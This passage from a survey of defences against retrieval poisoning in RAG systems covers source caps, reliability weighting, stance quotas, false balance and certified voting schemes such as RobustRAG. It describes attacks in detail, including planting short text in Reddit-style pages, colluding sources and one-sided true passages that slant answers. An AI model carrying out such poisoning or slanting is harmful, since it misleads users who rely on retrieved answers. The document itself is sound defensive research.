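Honest publishers create the same difficulty when they republish each other's work. If twenty newspapers print one agency report, a cap by site counts twenty origins, whereas grouping by upstream document would count one. Google supports a tag that publishers can use to mark the primary version of a duplicated page, and it also tries to rank original reporting above pages that merely cite it. But the tag only helps if publishers add it, and an attacker has no reason to. Text matching can find unlabelled copies but fails on rewritten ones, and it may also group an agency report with an article whose author checked the story and added to it.

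Material can also pass to a more trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites as sources. A system that retrieves one of these articles labels its origin "Wikipedia". If the system also retrieves the Pravda page that the article cites, a cap by site counts the two as separate origins, even though the claim came from Pravda in both cases.

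The opposite problem arises on platforms where many independent people write. If ten Reddit users had each tried a product themselves, a cap of one passage for the whole site would discard nine of their accounts of it. A cap of one passage per user account would keep all ten, but one person can run ten user accounts. A single page may also have dozens of authors, so no single label is correct for the whole page.

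Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied this last case in deep-research agents, systems that run many web searches and write a report from the results. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, pages that users can write or edit made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open-source agents retrieved. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

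The team then simulated an attacker who adds a sentence to one such page, for example in a Reddit comment. They did this by altering the search results before the agent received them. Adding as few as 13 words to one result put the attacker's invented product or company into 38% to 51% of reports from runs in which the search returned the altered text. Altering several pages raised this to between 42% and 62%, so a cap that held the attacker to one page would have achieved little. This case is only loosely comparable to the Titanic question, though, because a report that recommends several restaurants can include a false one without contradicting the rest. Removing all user-written pages, in effect a cap of zero, stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

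### RA-RAG

A cap allows the same number of passages from a careful source as from a careless one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents RA-RAG, which instead weights each source's vote by its estimated reliability. RA-RAG estimates reliability before deployment using a set of test questions, without needing anyone to supply the answers.

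For each test question, the system searches every source separately. The language model answers from that source's documents alone, or replies "I don't know". A filter changes an answer to "I don't know" if the documents do not support it, and another model groups answers that mean the same. All sources start with a weight of 1, so the first round is an ordinary majority vote. The system then calculates how often each source i agreed with the winning answers and converts the result into a new weight, where n is the number of sources:

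w_i = (questions on which source i gave the winning answer) / (questions on which source i gave any answer)

v_i = n · w_i − 1

It repeats the vote with the new weights and recalculates them until they stop changing. With nine sources, one that agrees with the winning answers 90% of the time ends up with a weight of 7.1, and one that agrees 10% of the time ends up with −0.1.

When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from the most to the least reliable and stops once four have given an answer. It then chooses the answer with the largest total weight. In one test with 1,000 sources, stopping at four reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

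In one published example, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Of six sources, three gave no date, two gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017, which is correct. A plain vote picks 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two 2018 sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the 2017 source at 0.89. The formula above gives them weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so 2017 wins by 4.34 to 1.48.

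For the main tests, Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources from three question-answering datasets. They used 200 questions per dataset to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. In the hardest version, a reliable source gave correct information 90% of the time and an adversary 10% of the time. These are the results for nine sources with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions:

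| Adversaries among nine sources | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG performed within about one percentage point of a version given the true reliability of every source. More than half of its answers were still correct when seven of the nine sources were adversaries, which seems to conflict with the principle that no rule can overcome a majority using the text alone.

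This happens because of how the benchmark generates false information. GPT-4o-mini wrote nine different wrong answers to each question, and each wrong source gives one of them, chosen at random and independently of the other sources. Two wrong sources therefore agree only one time in nine. With seven adversaries, the correct answer gets an average of 1.5 votes per question (1.08 from the two reliable sources and 0.42 from adversaries that happen to be right). Although the adversaries are a majority of the sources, their roughly 3.8 false votes per question are spread over nine answers, so each wrong answer gets an average of only 0.42 votes.

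If the adversaries all gave the same wrong answer, it would lead by about 3.8 votes to 1.5 in the first round. The adversaries would then agree with the winning answer most of the time and receive high reliability weights, while the two reliable sources would receive weights near zero. Later rounds would reinforce the error, and in use the system would consult the adversaries first. Even with only five colluding adversaries out of nine sources, the wrong answer would have a slight lead of 2.7 votes to 2.5. RA-RAG has no step that distinguishes copied agreement from independent agreement. A network that republishes the same claim on every site behaves much more like these colluding adversaries than like the benchmark, so the table gives little reason to expect RA-RAG to withstand such a network.

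Attackers who target a few questions pose a different problem. A site with no documents on the test questions has answered none of them, so the formula for w_i divides zero by zero and the operator has to choose a starting weight. A low weight also shuts out honest new sites, while a high one lets the attacker gain votes by creating more sites. Requiring a record of correct answers makes it harder to set up a trusted site, but perhaps not much harder, since an attacker can copy an encyclopedia and change one page. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that someone could hack a reliable account and use it to spread falsehoods before the next update of the estimates.

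Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on three real sources: two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. The system turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and checked it against the top 20 results from Google News. It estimated the politicians' reliability at 0.175 and 0.539, compared with 0.165 and 0.606 from fact-checkers' verdicts, and the X account's at 0.660, compared with 0.738 from manual checks. These estimates are good, but journalists had covered the claims widely, and the search results may have included the fact-checks themselves. They say that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare with.

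### Source diversity in historical question answering

Researchers also diversify origins for reasons unrelated to attacks. *HistoRAG* (2026), a framework for historians, reserves a quota of places in the retrieved list for each time window in the period under study. Ranking by similarity alone might fill the list with sources from a few years whose vocabulary matches the question. Unlike a cap, a quota guarantees places to a group even when its best passages rank low.

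*Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research* (Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether varied sources change the perspective of the answers. The team collected documents about Napoleon Bonaparte from several countries, in English, French and Dutch. The documents date from 1805 to 1819, according to the web page for the team's 2026 conference talk. Three Qwen3 models answered ten questions.

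The answers hardly differed on the usual similarity measures, which compare the words or embeddings of two answers. The team then analysed semantic frames, the kinds of situation that a text evokes. For example, one account of a campaign may describe an invasion and another a liberation, with different parties as aggressor and victim. The perspectives shifted substantially on this measure. The baseline answers gave a "flattened" view that was much the same in all three languages, while answers based on the documents varied more, in ways that depended on the language.

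So the choice of origins can change how an answer presents events even when standard scores barely move. An attack that changed an answer's tone but not its facts might not affect those scores or the attack success rate. However, the study covers only one historical figure and ten questions, and it mainly compares baseline answers with answers that use retrieval. It does not show how much perspectives would change if a system drew the same number of passages from more origins, as a cap would require.

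## Balancing the stances of the retrieved passages

An attacker can also slant an answer without planting anything false. For example, there are sound arguments for and against selling birth control without a prescription. An attacker who floods a corpus with true passages for one side can push the other side out of the retrieved list. If the passages differ in wording and sit on several sites, duplicate filters and origin caps will miss many of them. Stance balancing labels each passage as supporting, opposing or neutral on the claim in question, and limits how much of the list one stance can fill.

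### How closely answers follow the supplied arguments

*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how far language models change their stance when a prompt contains arguments on a disputed issue. The arguments came from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that sets out both sides of 107 American debates. With no arguments in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether historic statues should be removed. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only arguments against.

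One dissenting argument could undo much of this effect. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, in every trial when all the arguments were hostile, but in only 6.7% of trials when one favourable argument accompanied three hostile ones. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted the results by more than 50% on at least one issue. An attacker therefore gains a lot by excluding the other side completely, and a defence can remove much of that advantage by getting one or two of the excluded passages back into the list.

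Training a model to stay out of politics offers little protection. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83% of trials without arguments, but it stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

### Epistemic Bias Injection

*Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) presents an attack that uses one-sided passages. The attacker can add passages to the corpus but cannot see the retriever, the honest passages or the answering model. For each question, a language model is told to stay factually accurate and writes up to ten passages that argue for the same side in different words.

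Wu and Saxena ran honest and planted passages through WikiCheck, an automatic fact-checker that compares single sentences with Wikipedia. It reached no verdict on about 70% of the sentences in each group. Of the rest, it supported 63% in the honest passages and 73% or 79% in the planted ones, depending on which side the attacker favoured, so the planted passages looked slightly more reliable. A fact-checker assesses only what a passage says, so it cannot detect this bias, which comes from what the whole list of passages leaves out.

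One of their example questions is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The planted passage reports that several parents noticed persistent fatigue in their children after vaccination. Parents may well have reported this, but their reports do not show that the vaccine caused the fatigue. The slanted answer is that the vaccine is generally safe but has raised concerns among some experts.

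To measure bias, Wu and Saxena place passages on a scale that runs from one viewpoint to the other. They take several passages with different views on a question and use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction in which the embeddings vary most. A passage's polarization score is its position along that direction:

PS(p) = u · E(p), where u is the unit vector that maximises the variance of u · E(p) over the chosen passages.

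The bias of a passage or an answer is the distance between its score and the score of a reference, such as the answer the system gives without an attack. On 50 questions, the scores put passages in nearly the same order as GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each one supported or opposed the proposition (a rank correlation of 0.896, where 1 means the same order). Wu and Saxena have not yet compared the scores with the judgements of independent human raters. Because the method uses no stance labels, it may measure subject matter if the passages differ more in subject than in opinion.

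Their defence, BiasDef, uses the same score to filter the list:

1. The system retrieves more candidates than it needs, finds the direction of greatest variation among them and gives each one a polarization score.
2. It tries every possible relevance cut-off and compares the scores of the passages above it with those below. It keeps the cut-off at which the two sets of scores differ most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The passages above the cut-off become suspects.
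3. It releases suspects whose scores resemble those of the other passages, as long as this makes the two groups more distinct. It then adds any passages whose embeddings lie close to the remaining suspects.
4. It discards the suspects and passes the five most relevant of the remaining candidates to the language model.

The filter is based on the reasoning that a planted passage must be highly relevant to enter the list and extreme to slant the answer. Wu and Saxena prove that if every planted passage is both more relevant and more extreme than every honest one, the correct cut-off is a local maximum of the divergence. Only about three quarters of the passages they planted had both properties. When they planted ten per question, roughly 10% of the passages with both properties evaded the filter, compared with just over 30% of the others.

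The main test used 452 questions, a corpus of 4,662 Wikipedia pages and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows the results with ten planted passages per question, about as many as the honest ones. Each cell gives one figure for each side the attacker might favour. The last column gives the shift in the answers' polarization scores as a percentage of their average size without an attack. SMART is a determinantal method that also accounts for contradictions between passages.

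| Selection method | Places held by planted passages | Places held by relevant honest passages | Shift in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% / 97% | 1% / 2% | 132% / 203% |
| MMR | 27% / 29% | 34% / 34% | 85% / 139% |
| SMART | 23% / 23% | 37% / 36% | 68% / 100% |
| BiasDef | 20% / 20% | 49% / 49% | 29% / 22% |

MMR and SMART kept out most of the planted passages but filled many of the places with irrelevant ones, and the answers still shifted substantially. BiasDef did better on all three measures, but its results were uneven. Planted passages took up 20% of the places on average, although BiasDef removed every planted passage for more than 70% of questions. If that rate also holds with ten planted passages, they took up about two thirds of the places on the remaining questions.

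Without an attack, BiasDef lowered the share of retrieval slots filled by relevant passages from 64% to 56%. Like GuardRAG, it can wrongly flag agreement among legitimate passages as a sign of an attack.

Wu and Saxena leave open how large a shift would change a reader's mind. In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how readers react to a related attack, which spreads slanted evidence across many questions about a topic. They divided 81 students into three groups, two of which used a manipulated system to ask about Joe Biden and LeBron James. In the group that reported its own opinions, 52% moved towards the attacker's position. In the group that looked for signs of manipulation, only 22% correctly identified the target for Biden and 7% for James. Gong and colleagues also tried rewriting every retrieved passage in neutral language, but this did little against attacks that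 rely on factual evidence because it changes the passages' tone and not their selection.

### The Stance-Balancing Middleware

BiasDef tries to work out which passages an attacker planted. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, avoid that problem by reserving places for each stance, whoever wrote the passages. Their Stance-Balancing Middleware sits between the retriever and the language model:

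1. The system retrieves 50 passages, and a classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. The classifier is a small language model that Yang and colleagues trained on 1,898 labelled documents.
2. Working down the ranking, the system picks up to two supporting passages, two opposing passages and one neutral passage.
3. If the top 20 contain too few passages of one stance, it continues the search for that stance down to rank 50.
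4. If it still has fewer than five passages, it fills the remaining places in order of rank, regardless of stance.
5. It adds an instruction to the prompt. This warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced, tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side evenly, and asks for an answer that reflects the disagreement if the question is genuinely contested.

The test covered 210 questions, five on each of 42 controversial topics. Yang and colleagues planted two, four, five or seven passages per topic, either all supporting or all opposing. Two annotators checked 252 of the 588 planted passages and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 252 to be one-sided and supported by their sources.

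At the four levels, planted passages made up an average of 6.4%, 11.9%, 14.4% and 18.9% of the ProCon documents on a topic. The poison share f differs from these percentages because it counts only retrieved passages. At the highest level, an undefended model read five passages per question. An average of 1.74 of them were planted passages in the supporting version of the attack, and 1.42 in the opposing version. The average f was therefore about 0.35 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, well short of a majority.

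Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, and GPT-5-mini labelled each one as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels, which equals the share of supporting answers minus the share of opposing ones. It was +0.043 without planted passages. Planted supporting passages raised it to +0.115 at the lowest level and +0.373 at the highest, while opposing passages lowered it to −0.129 and −0.325.

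At the two highest levels, Yang and colleagues also tested the quota and the instruction separately:

| Planted passages | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Quota and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

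The quota provides most of the protection. The instruction alone barely helped against opposing passages, presumably because it cannot add arguments missing from the retrieved passages. Wu and Saxena's prompt also told the model to think critically, and their attack still worked.

The full method reduced the estimated bias on both sides at all four levels, though the reductions at the lowest level were not statistically significant. It also worked with four other models. With supporting passages at the 18.9% level, their scores fell from between +0.318 and +0.495 to between +0.045 and +0.063.

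A score near zero does not prove that each answer is balanced, because a system that argued strongly for half the proposals and strongly against the other half would also score zero. A test without planted passages provides better evidence. GPT-5.4 rated how well each answer covered the relevant arguments, and the average rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 with the middleware, while the ratings for accuracy and source support hardly changed. Two human raters who compared 50 pairs of answers also gave the middleware higher marks for coverage.

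The quota can fail when a stance is missing or the classifier mislabels one. On over-the-counter birth control, one search found no neutral passage in the top 50, so a third supporting passage filled the free place. This happened in 2.4% of cases. Mislabeling was more common. At least one of the five chosen passages had the wrong label for 30% of questions in the supporting version and 23% in the opposing version. In one case, planted passages argued for electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. Because of their hostile tone, the classifier labeled two of them as opposing the machines, and they filled the places reserved for opposing passages. The final list contained four supporting passages, all planted, and no opposing ones. Without the middleware, three of the five would have been planted.

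### Stance balance compared with content diversity

MMR, which penalises passages that resemble those already chosen, also spreads the list out, but by content and not by stance. Yang and colleagues compared it with the quota and with a random choice of five passages from the top 20, all without the added instruction:

| Method | Planted passages per list (supporting) | Stance score | Planted passages per list (opposing) | Stance score |
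|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.743 | +0.373 | 1.424 | −0.325 |
| Random choice | 1.267 | +0.330 | 1.152 | −0.234 |
| MMR | 1.048 | +0.197 | 0.900 | −0.148 |
| Stance quota | 1.181 | +0.153 | 0.986 | +0.038 |

When the planted passages opposed the proposal, MMR admitted fewer of them than the quota did (0.900 versus 0.986) but left more bias (−0.148 versus +0.038), probably because honest passages also affect the slant of an answer. MMR can select five passages that differ in wording and argument but all oppose a proposal. The quota normally admits at most two opposing passages, whether honest or planted.

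When the planted passages were supporting, the quota had no clear advantage over MMR. Their scores differed by only 0.043, and the confidence interval included zero. The comparison may also slightly favour the quota, because the quota could draw from the top 50 passages while MMR chose only from the top 20.

### False balance

A quota for each stance makes sense when both sides have reasonable arguments, but on a settled factual question it reserves places for passages that support a false answer. Critics of journalism use the term "false balance" for presenting two positions as equals when the evidence clearly favours one, as BBC Radio Cambridgeshire did in 2018 when it staged a debate on whether climate change is real.

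Suppose the middleware treats "the Titanic sank in the Pacific" as a claim with two sides. Six passages in the list of ten support it and four oppose it. The quota keeps two of each, which turns the attacker's lead into a tie. If no neutral passage appears by rank 50, the fifth place goes to the highest-ranked passage left over. That may well be another of the attacker's, which would give the false claim a three-to-two majority.

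The quota does more harm when the attack is weak. Suppose nothing in the top 20 supports the Pacific, and the attacker's only two passages rank 31st and 44th. A retriever that passes on the top five would not show them to the language model. But the quota requires two supporting passages, so the system searches down to rank 50 and promotes these two. The poison share rises from 0 to 0.4, a level at which PoisonedRAG succeeded on most questions in Zou and colleagues' test. The quota could also promote two false passages without an attacker, if one were a joke and the other an honest mistake.

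A current model would probably reject the Pacific from memory, but its memory would be less help with the founding date of a small firm. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) offers some reassurance, since it found that models do not switch to false balance when a user expresses doubt about settled science. But that finding is about the effect of a user's opinion, whereas a quota changes the evidence in the prompt. The prompt in Yang and colleagues' tests also told the model to answer only from the retrieved documents, which discourages it from correcting them.

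Research on news readers suggests that false balance can mislead people even when they have the correct figures. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* describes an experiment by the researcher Koehler, in which some participants saw how many experts took each side and others also read comments from both sides. On uncontroversial issues, those who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe that experts agreed. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that such doubt can be rational, because a report of a dispute may be the only evidence a lay reader has about how the expert evidence divides. The slanted answer about the HPV vaccine is such a report, and a stance quota could produce a similar one without any attack.

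One remedy is to state where the weight of the evidence lies. According to Northwestern University (2022), the psychologists Imundo and Rapp found that emphasising the expert consensus on climate change reduced the weight participants gave to deniers. A RAG system could do the same, or include more passages from the better-supported side, but it would need to learn the consensus from a source other than the retrieved passages, because an attacker can change how many of them support each side.

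### Deciding which questions are contested

Supporters of quotas can reply that quotas are meant only for contested questions. Yang and colleagues design theirs for questions that lack a universally accepted answer and have evidence for more than one position, and they drew their topics from a public list of controversies. But the middleware does not check whether a new question meets these criteria. The model receives an added instruction to consider whether the question is contested, but only after the middleware has used the quota to select the passages.

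An operator could use a list that editors maintain, such as ProCon's. Editors would keep the Titanic off it, but no list can cover every question. Gong and colleagues tested a safeguard that tells the model to stay neutral on one named topic. Their attack still affected about 60% as many questions as it did without the safeguard, because many of the affected questions were only indirectly related to the topic. For example, a safeguard for the question of whether there is an AI bubble in the stock market might not apply to a question about Microsoft shares. A quota tied to listed topics would probably miss such questions too. A topic can also include both settled and disputed questions. The safety of the HPV vaccine is largely settled, but people reasonably disagree about whether employers should require vaccination.

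A classifier could cover more questions, but it might detect public disagreement rather than evenly divided evidence. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) uses one based on 3,561 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, at least ten annotators judged whether people would be likely to argue about it. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). More importantly, people argue about evolution and climate change even though the evidence is not evenly divided, so such a classifier could turn on the quota for the questions where false balance does the most damage.

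Language models may not be better judges. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) tested eight of them on questions with several answers and found that they struggled to tell which answers conflicted, though newer models may do better.

If the system instead treated a question as contested whenever the retrieved passages disagreed, an attacker could control when the quota applies. Two planted passages placing the Titanic in the Pacific would make its location look disputed and trigger the quota. An attacker could also make a really contested question look settled by filling the list with passages from one side, so that the quota would not apply.

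Mistaking a settled question for a contested one is the more serious error, because the quota may then promote a falsehood that ordinary retrieval would have left out. The opposite error leaves the answer only as slanted as it would have been without the quota. It therefore seems safer to apply the quota only when there is independent evidence of a real dispute.

Voting over passages suits questions with one correct answer, but on a contested question it favours whichever side has more passages. Gong and colleagues left RobustRAG out of their tests partly for this reason, saying that filters like it amplify polarisation.

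## Voting on answers from single passages and from groups of k

For a question with one correct answer, a system can leave the retrieved list unchanged and use voting. The model answers separately from each part of the list, which can be one passage (k = 1) or a group of k passages, and the system then combines the answers.

### RobustRAG

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, which they describe as the first defence with a proof about a RAG system's answers. By default, RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately, or reply "I don't know" if the passage does not help.

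For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts the answers and picks the most common one. Free text is harder to count, because "the North Atlantic" and "it sank in the North Atlantic Ocean" are different strings with the same meaning. RobustRAG has two ways of dealing with this. The first, keyword aggregation, has three steps:

1. The system sets aside the "I don't know" replies and extracts keywords and short phrases from the rest. It counts each keyword once per reply, however often the reply repeats it.
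2. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. The threshold is α · n or β, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of replies that gave an answer.
3. The model answers the question from the remaining keywords, listed in alphabetical order, without seeing the passages.

In the short-answer tests, α was 0.2 and β was 3, so with ten passages the threshold never exceeds two. In the Titanic list, "Pacific" has a count of six and "North Atlantic" a count of four. Both pass, and the model then receives them without their counts. Two planted passages that agree will always get their answer through this filter, and one is enough if five or fewer passages yield an answer.

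The second way, decoding aggregation, combines the passages while the model is writing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG calculates these probabilities separately for each passage and adds them up. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages. A planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, whatever text it contains. The method needs access to token probabilities, and Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many calls to the model.

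### The voting certificate

A certificate is a proof that the output, or some stated property of it, stays the same under every attack that controls at most m retrieved passages. It is easiest to derive for a plain majority vote.

Suppose an attacker injects m passages into a clean list of N. The list still has N places, so m honest passages drop out. Injection does not change the order of the honest passages, so the ones that drop out are the m lowest-ranked. The other N − m keep their votes, because the model reads each of them alone. The planted passages can add at most m votes to any one answer. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the remaining honest passages, the leading answer is therefore certain to win when

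v₁ − v₂ > m

If N = 10 passages are retrieved and m = 2 of them are planted, eight are honest. When the honest votes split 6, 1 and 1, the leading answer is ahead by five, which is more than the two planted votes. The attacker does best by giving both planted votes to one of the runners-up, which still loses six to three.

The result depends on how many honest passages contain the answer. Suppose three of the eight give the correct answer, one gives a wrong answer and four yield "I don't know". The correct answer now leads by only two votes, and the attacker can force a tie at three votes each. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method of this kind can work unless the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. This condition is stricter than a poison share below one half. Zhang and colleagues found low counts of relevant passages, which suggests that many questions may not meet it.

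An attacker who can edit existing pages is harder to resist, because each edit can move a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. To withstand m edited passages, the lead among all N original votes must exceed 2m. With Mistral 7B and one edited passage in ten, the share of questions that Xiang and colleagues could certify fell from 71% to 59% for multiple-choice questions, and from 29% to 13% for Natural Questions with decoding aggregation.

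The procedure needs the clean list and the correct answer, so it can measure robustness on a test set but cannot label answers in live use. An operator can still apply similar arithmetic to a live list. If an answer leads by more than m votes and at most m passages are planted, it would still lead after losing m votes, so it also leads among the honest passages on the list. Neither calculation shows whether the honest passages are right.

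The same reasoning applies to decoding aggregation. The planted passages can change the gap between two tokens by at most m, so the leading token is safe if its lead among the honest passages exceeds η + m. If the lead is somewhat smaller, the attacker may be able to make the system write the no-retrieval token instead. In that case, the certification follows both possibilities to the end of the answer and takes the worst result.

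For keyword aggregation, the procedure sorts keywords into those that will certainly pass the threshold, those that cannot pass it, and those that the attacker can push over it. It then tries every combination of the third group, but it takes these keywords only from honest replies. With α = 0.2 and four or fewer honest replies, one planted passage can get a keyword that appears in none of those replies past the threshold, and the published procedure does not cover this case. Unless the code handles it separately, some of the certified figures for keyword aggregation may be too high.

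### Certified and measured results for RobustRAG

The original tests used 100 questions per question-answering dataset, the top ten Google results for each question, and one planted passage (f = 0.1). RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news. These are the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task and aggregation | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
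| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, majority vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, decoding | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |

The last column is the share of questions that RobustRAG will answer correctly whatever the planted passage contains. Isolating the passages reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, but for short answers the proof covers only about a third of the questions.

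RobustRAG did much better against actual attacks. On RealtimeQA short answers with keyword aggregation, it answered 64% of questions correctly under PoisonedRAG, and the attack succeeded on 11%, compared with 9% and 76% for the undefended system. Its accuracy against the best possible attack must lie between the certified 34% and the measured 64%. Certified accuracy declines as the number of planted passages grows. On multiple-choice questions with Mistral 7B, it was still above 50% with three planted passages in ten, but fell to zero with five.

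These models are now old, and later comparisons come from developers of competing defences. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With one planted passage in ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 3% to 13% of questions from MS MARCO, 6% to 18% from Natural Questions and 23% to 34% from HotpotQA. With two planted passages from different attacks, the highest success rate on HotpotQA was 52%. The low keyword threshold may partly explain these success rates, if the paper used keyword aggregation with the original settings.

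RobustRAG also lost accuracy on HotpotQA without any attack. It answered 55% to 57% of questions correctly, compared with 71% to 76% for ordinary RAG. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two passages, and a model that reads one passage at a time cannot combine them. The size of this loss is uncertain, because Tan and colleagues found no loss with Mistral 7B and a loss of 11 percentage points with Vicuna 7B.

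### Groups of more than one passage

The question about Kasper Schmeichel's father shows why groups can help. One passage may name the father, and another may give the title he received. A model can answer if it reads both, but has to guess or abstain if it reads only one.

Few groups contain both, though. If the system forms every possible group of k passages, the share containing two particular passages is k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)). With N = 10, one of the 45 pairs contains both passages, as do eight of the 120 groups of three. Most groups lack at least one of the facts, so the correct answer can win only if the system ignores abstentions and the other groups' answers do not converge on the same wrong guess.

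Larger groups also give each planted passage more influence. With N passages in total, each one appears in k/N of the possible groups. If N is ten, that is a tenth of the groups when k = 1 and half when k = 5.

The number of planted passages that the system can tolerate follows from counting. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k passages from N. An all-honest group takes all its members from the N − m honest passages, so there are C(N − m, k) such groups. They form a majority when

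C(N − m, k) > ½ · C(N, k)

For N = 10, the condition gives these limits:

| k | All groups | Largest tolerated m | All-honest groups at that m | All-honest groups with one more planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 2 | 28 | 21 |
| 3 | 120 | 1 | 84 | 56 |
| 4 | 210 | 1 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 252 | 0 | 252 | 126 |

At k = 5, a single planted passage leaves exactly half of the groups clean, which is not a majority. If a fraction f of the passages in a long list is planted, about (1 − f)^k of the groups are clean. A clean majority therefore requires f to stay below 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is 50% for single passages, 29% for pairs and 21% for groups of three.

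Meeting the condition does not guarantee a correct answer, because all-honest groups can disagree or abstain. The correct answer can also win when the condition is not met, because a group with a planted passage does not always answer wrongly. With N = 10, k = 3 and m = 2, there is one more planted passage than the condition allows. There are 56 all-honest groups, 56 with one planted passage and eight with both. If every all-honest group answers correctly and one planted passage always determines its group's answer, the attacker wins by 64 to 56. If the model instead follows the majority within each group, only the eight groups with both planted passages answer wrongly, and the correct answer wins by 112 to 8.

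The outcome therefore depends on how often a single planted passage makes a group's answer wrong. If every group with both planted passages gives a wrong answer, the attack succeeds only if about 93% of the groups with one planted passage do too. With one planted passage in a list of five, PoisonedRAG's success rate was well below 93% and CorruptRAG's was close to it, though one passage may have more influence in a group of three.

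Grouping does not help once the attacker has a majority of the list. In the Titanic example, 40% of the passages are honest, but only four of the 120 groups of three contain only honest passages. Even if the model follows the majority within each group, the attacker wins the 80 groups with at least two Pacific passages, so the attacker's share rises from 60% of the passages to 67% of the groups.

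### Disjoint groups

RobustRAG instead cuts the ranked list into consecutive blocks of k, so each passage belongs to only one group. With N = 10, this gives 10, 5, 4, 3 and 2 groups for k = 1 to 5. Each planted passage contaminates at most one group, so uncontaminated groups remain a majority with up to 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0 planted passages, respectively.

These limits match those in the table above, but the model has far fewer groups to read. In longer lists, forming all possible groups has a small advantage because planted passages often appear in the same group and so contaminate fewer groups. With 20 passages, the system tolerates five planted ones if it uses all pairs and four if it uses ten disjoint pairs. Disjoint grouping may also separate two passages that the model needs to read together.

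Injection also shifts the boundaries between groups. If the attacker places a passage at the top of a list grouped into the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), the new pairs are (planted, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). The planted passage contaminates one group but changes the membership of all three. The certificate therefore has to cover every position the planted passages could take.

In a test of RobustRAG on RealtimeQA, decoding aggregation with Mistral 7B scored 7 percentage points below ordinary RAG when k = 1. Using groups of three removed that loss. Certified accuracy fell gradually as the groups grew, which was expected from the arithmetic.

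### PRA-RAG

PRA-RAG, the defence designed by Tan and colleagues, forms all possible groups but does not have the model answer from each one. It looks for agreement among the groups' embeddings:

1. The system retrieves N passages, eight by default, and forms every group of k, usually three. This gives 56 groups.
2. It embeds each passage and joins the embeddings within a group end to end, in order of rank, to make one long vector per group.
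3. It measures the angle between every two vectors. For each group, it finds the smallest radius that takes in more than half of all groups, and it chooses the group whose radius is smallest.
4. It averages the embeddings of the passages in the chosen group, giving more weight to passages that are closer to the question, and passes the result to the language model.

An open model can take the averaged embedding directly. For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, Tan and colleagues first used Llama 3 8B to turn it into text.

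The joining in step 2 can put two groups far apart even if they share most of their passages. The groups (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) share two passages, but neither is in the same position in both vectors. An attacker who changes the ranking can therefore affect the distances between groups as well as their contents.

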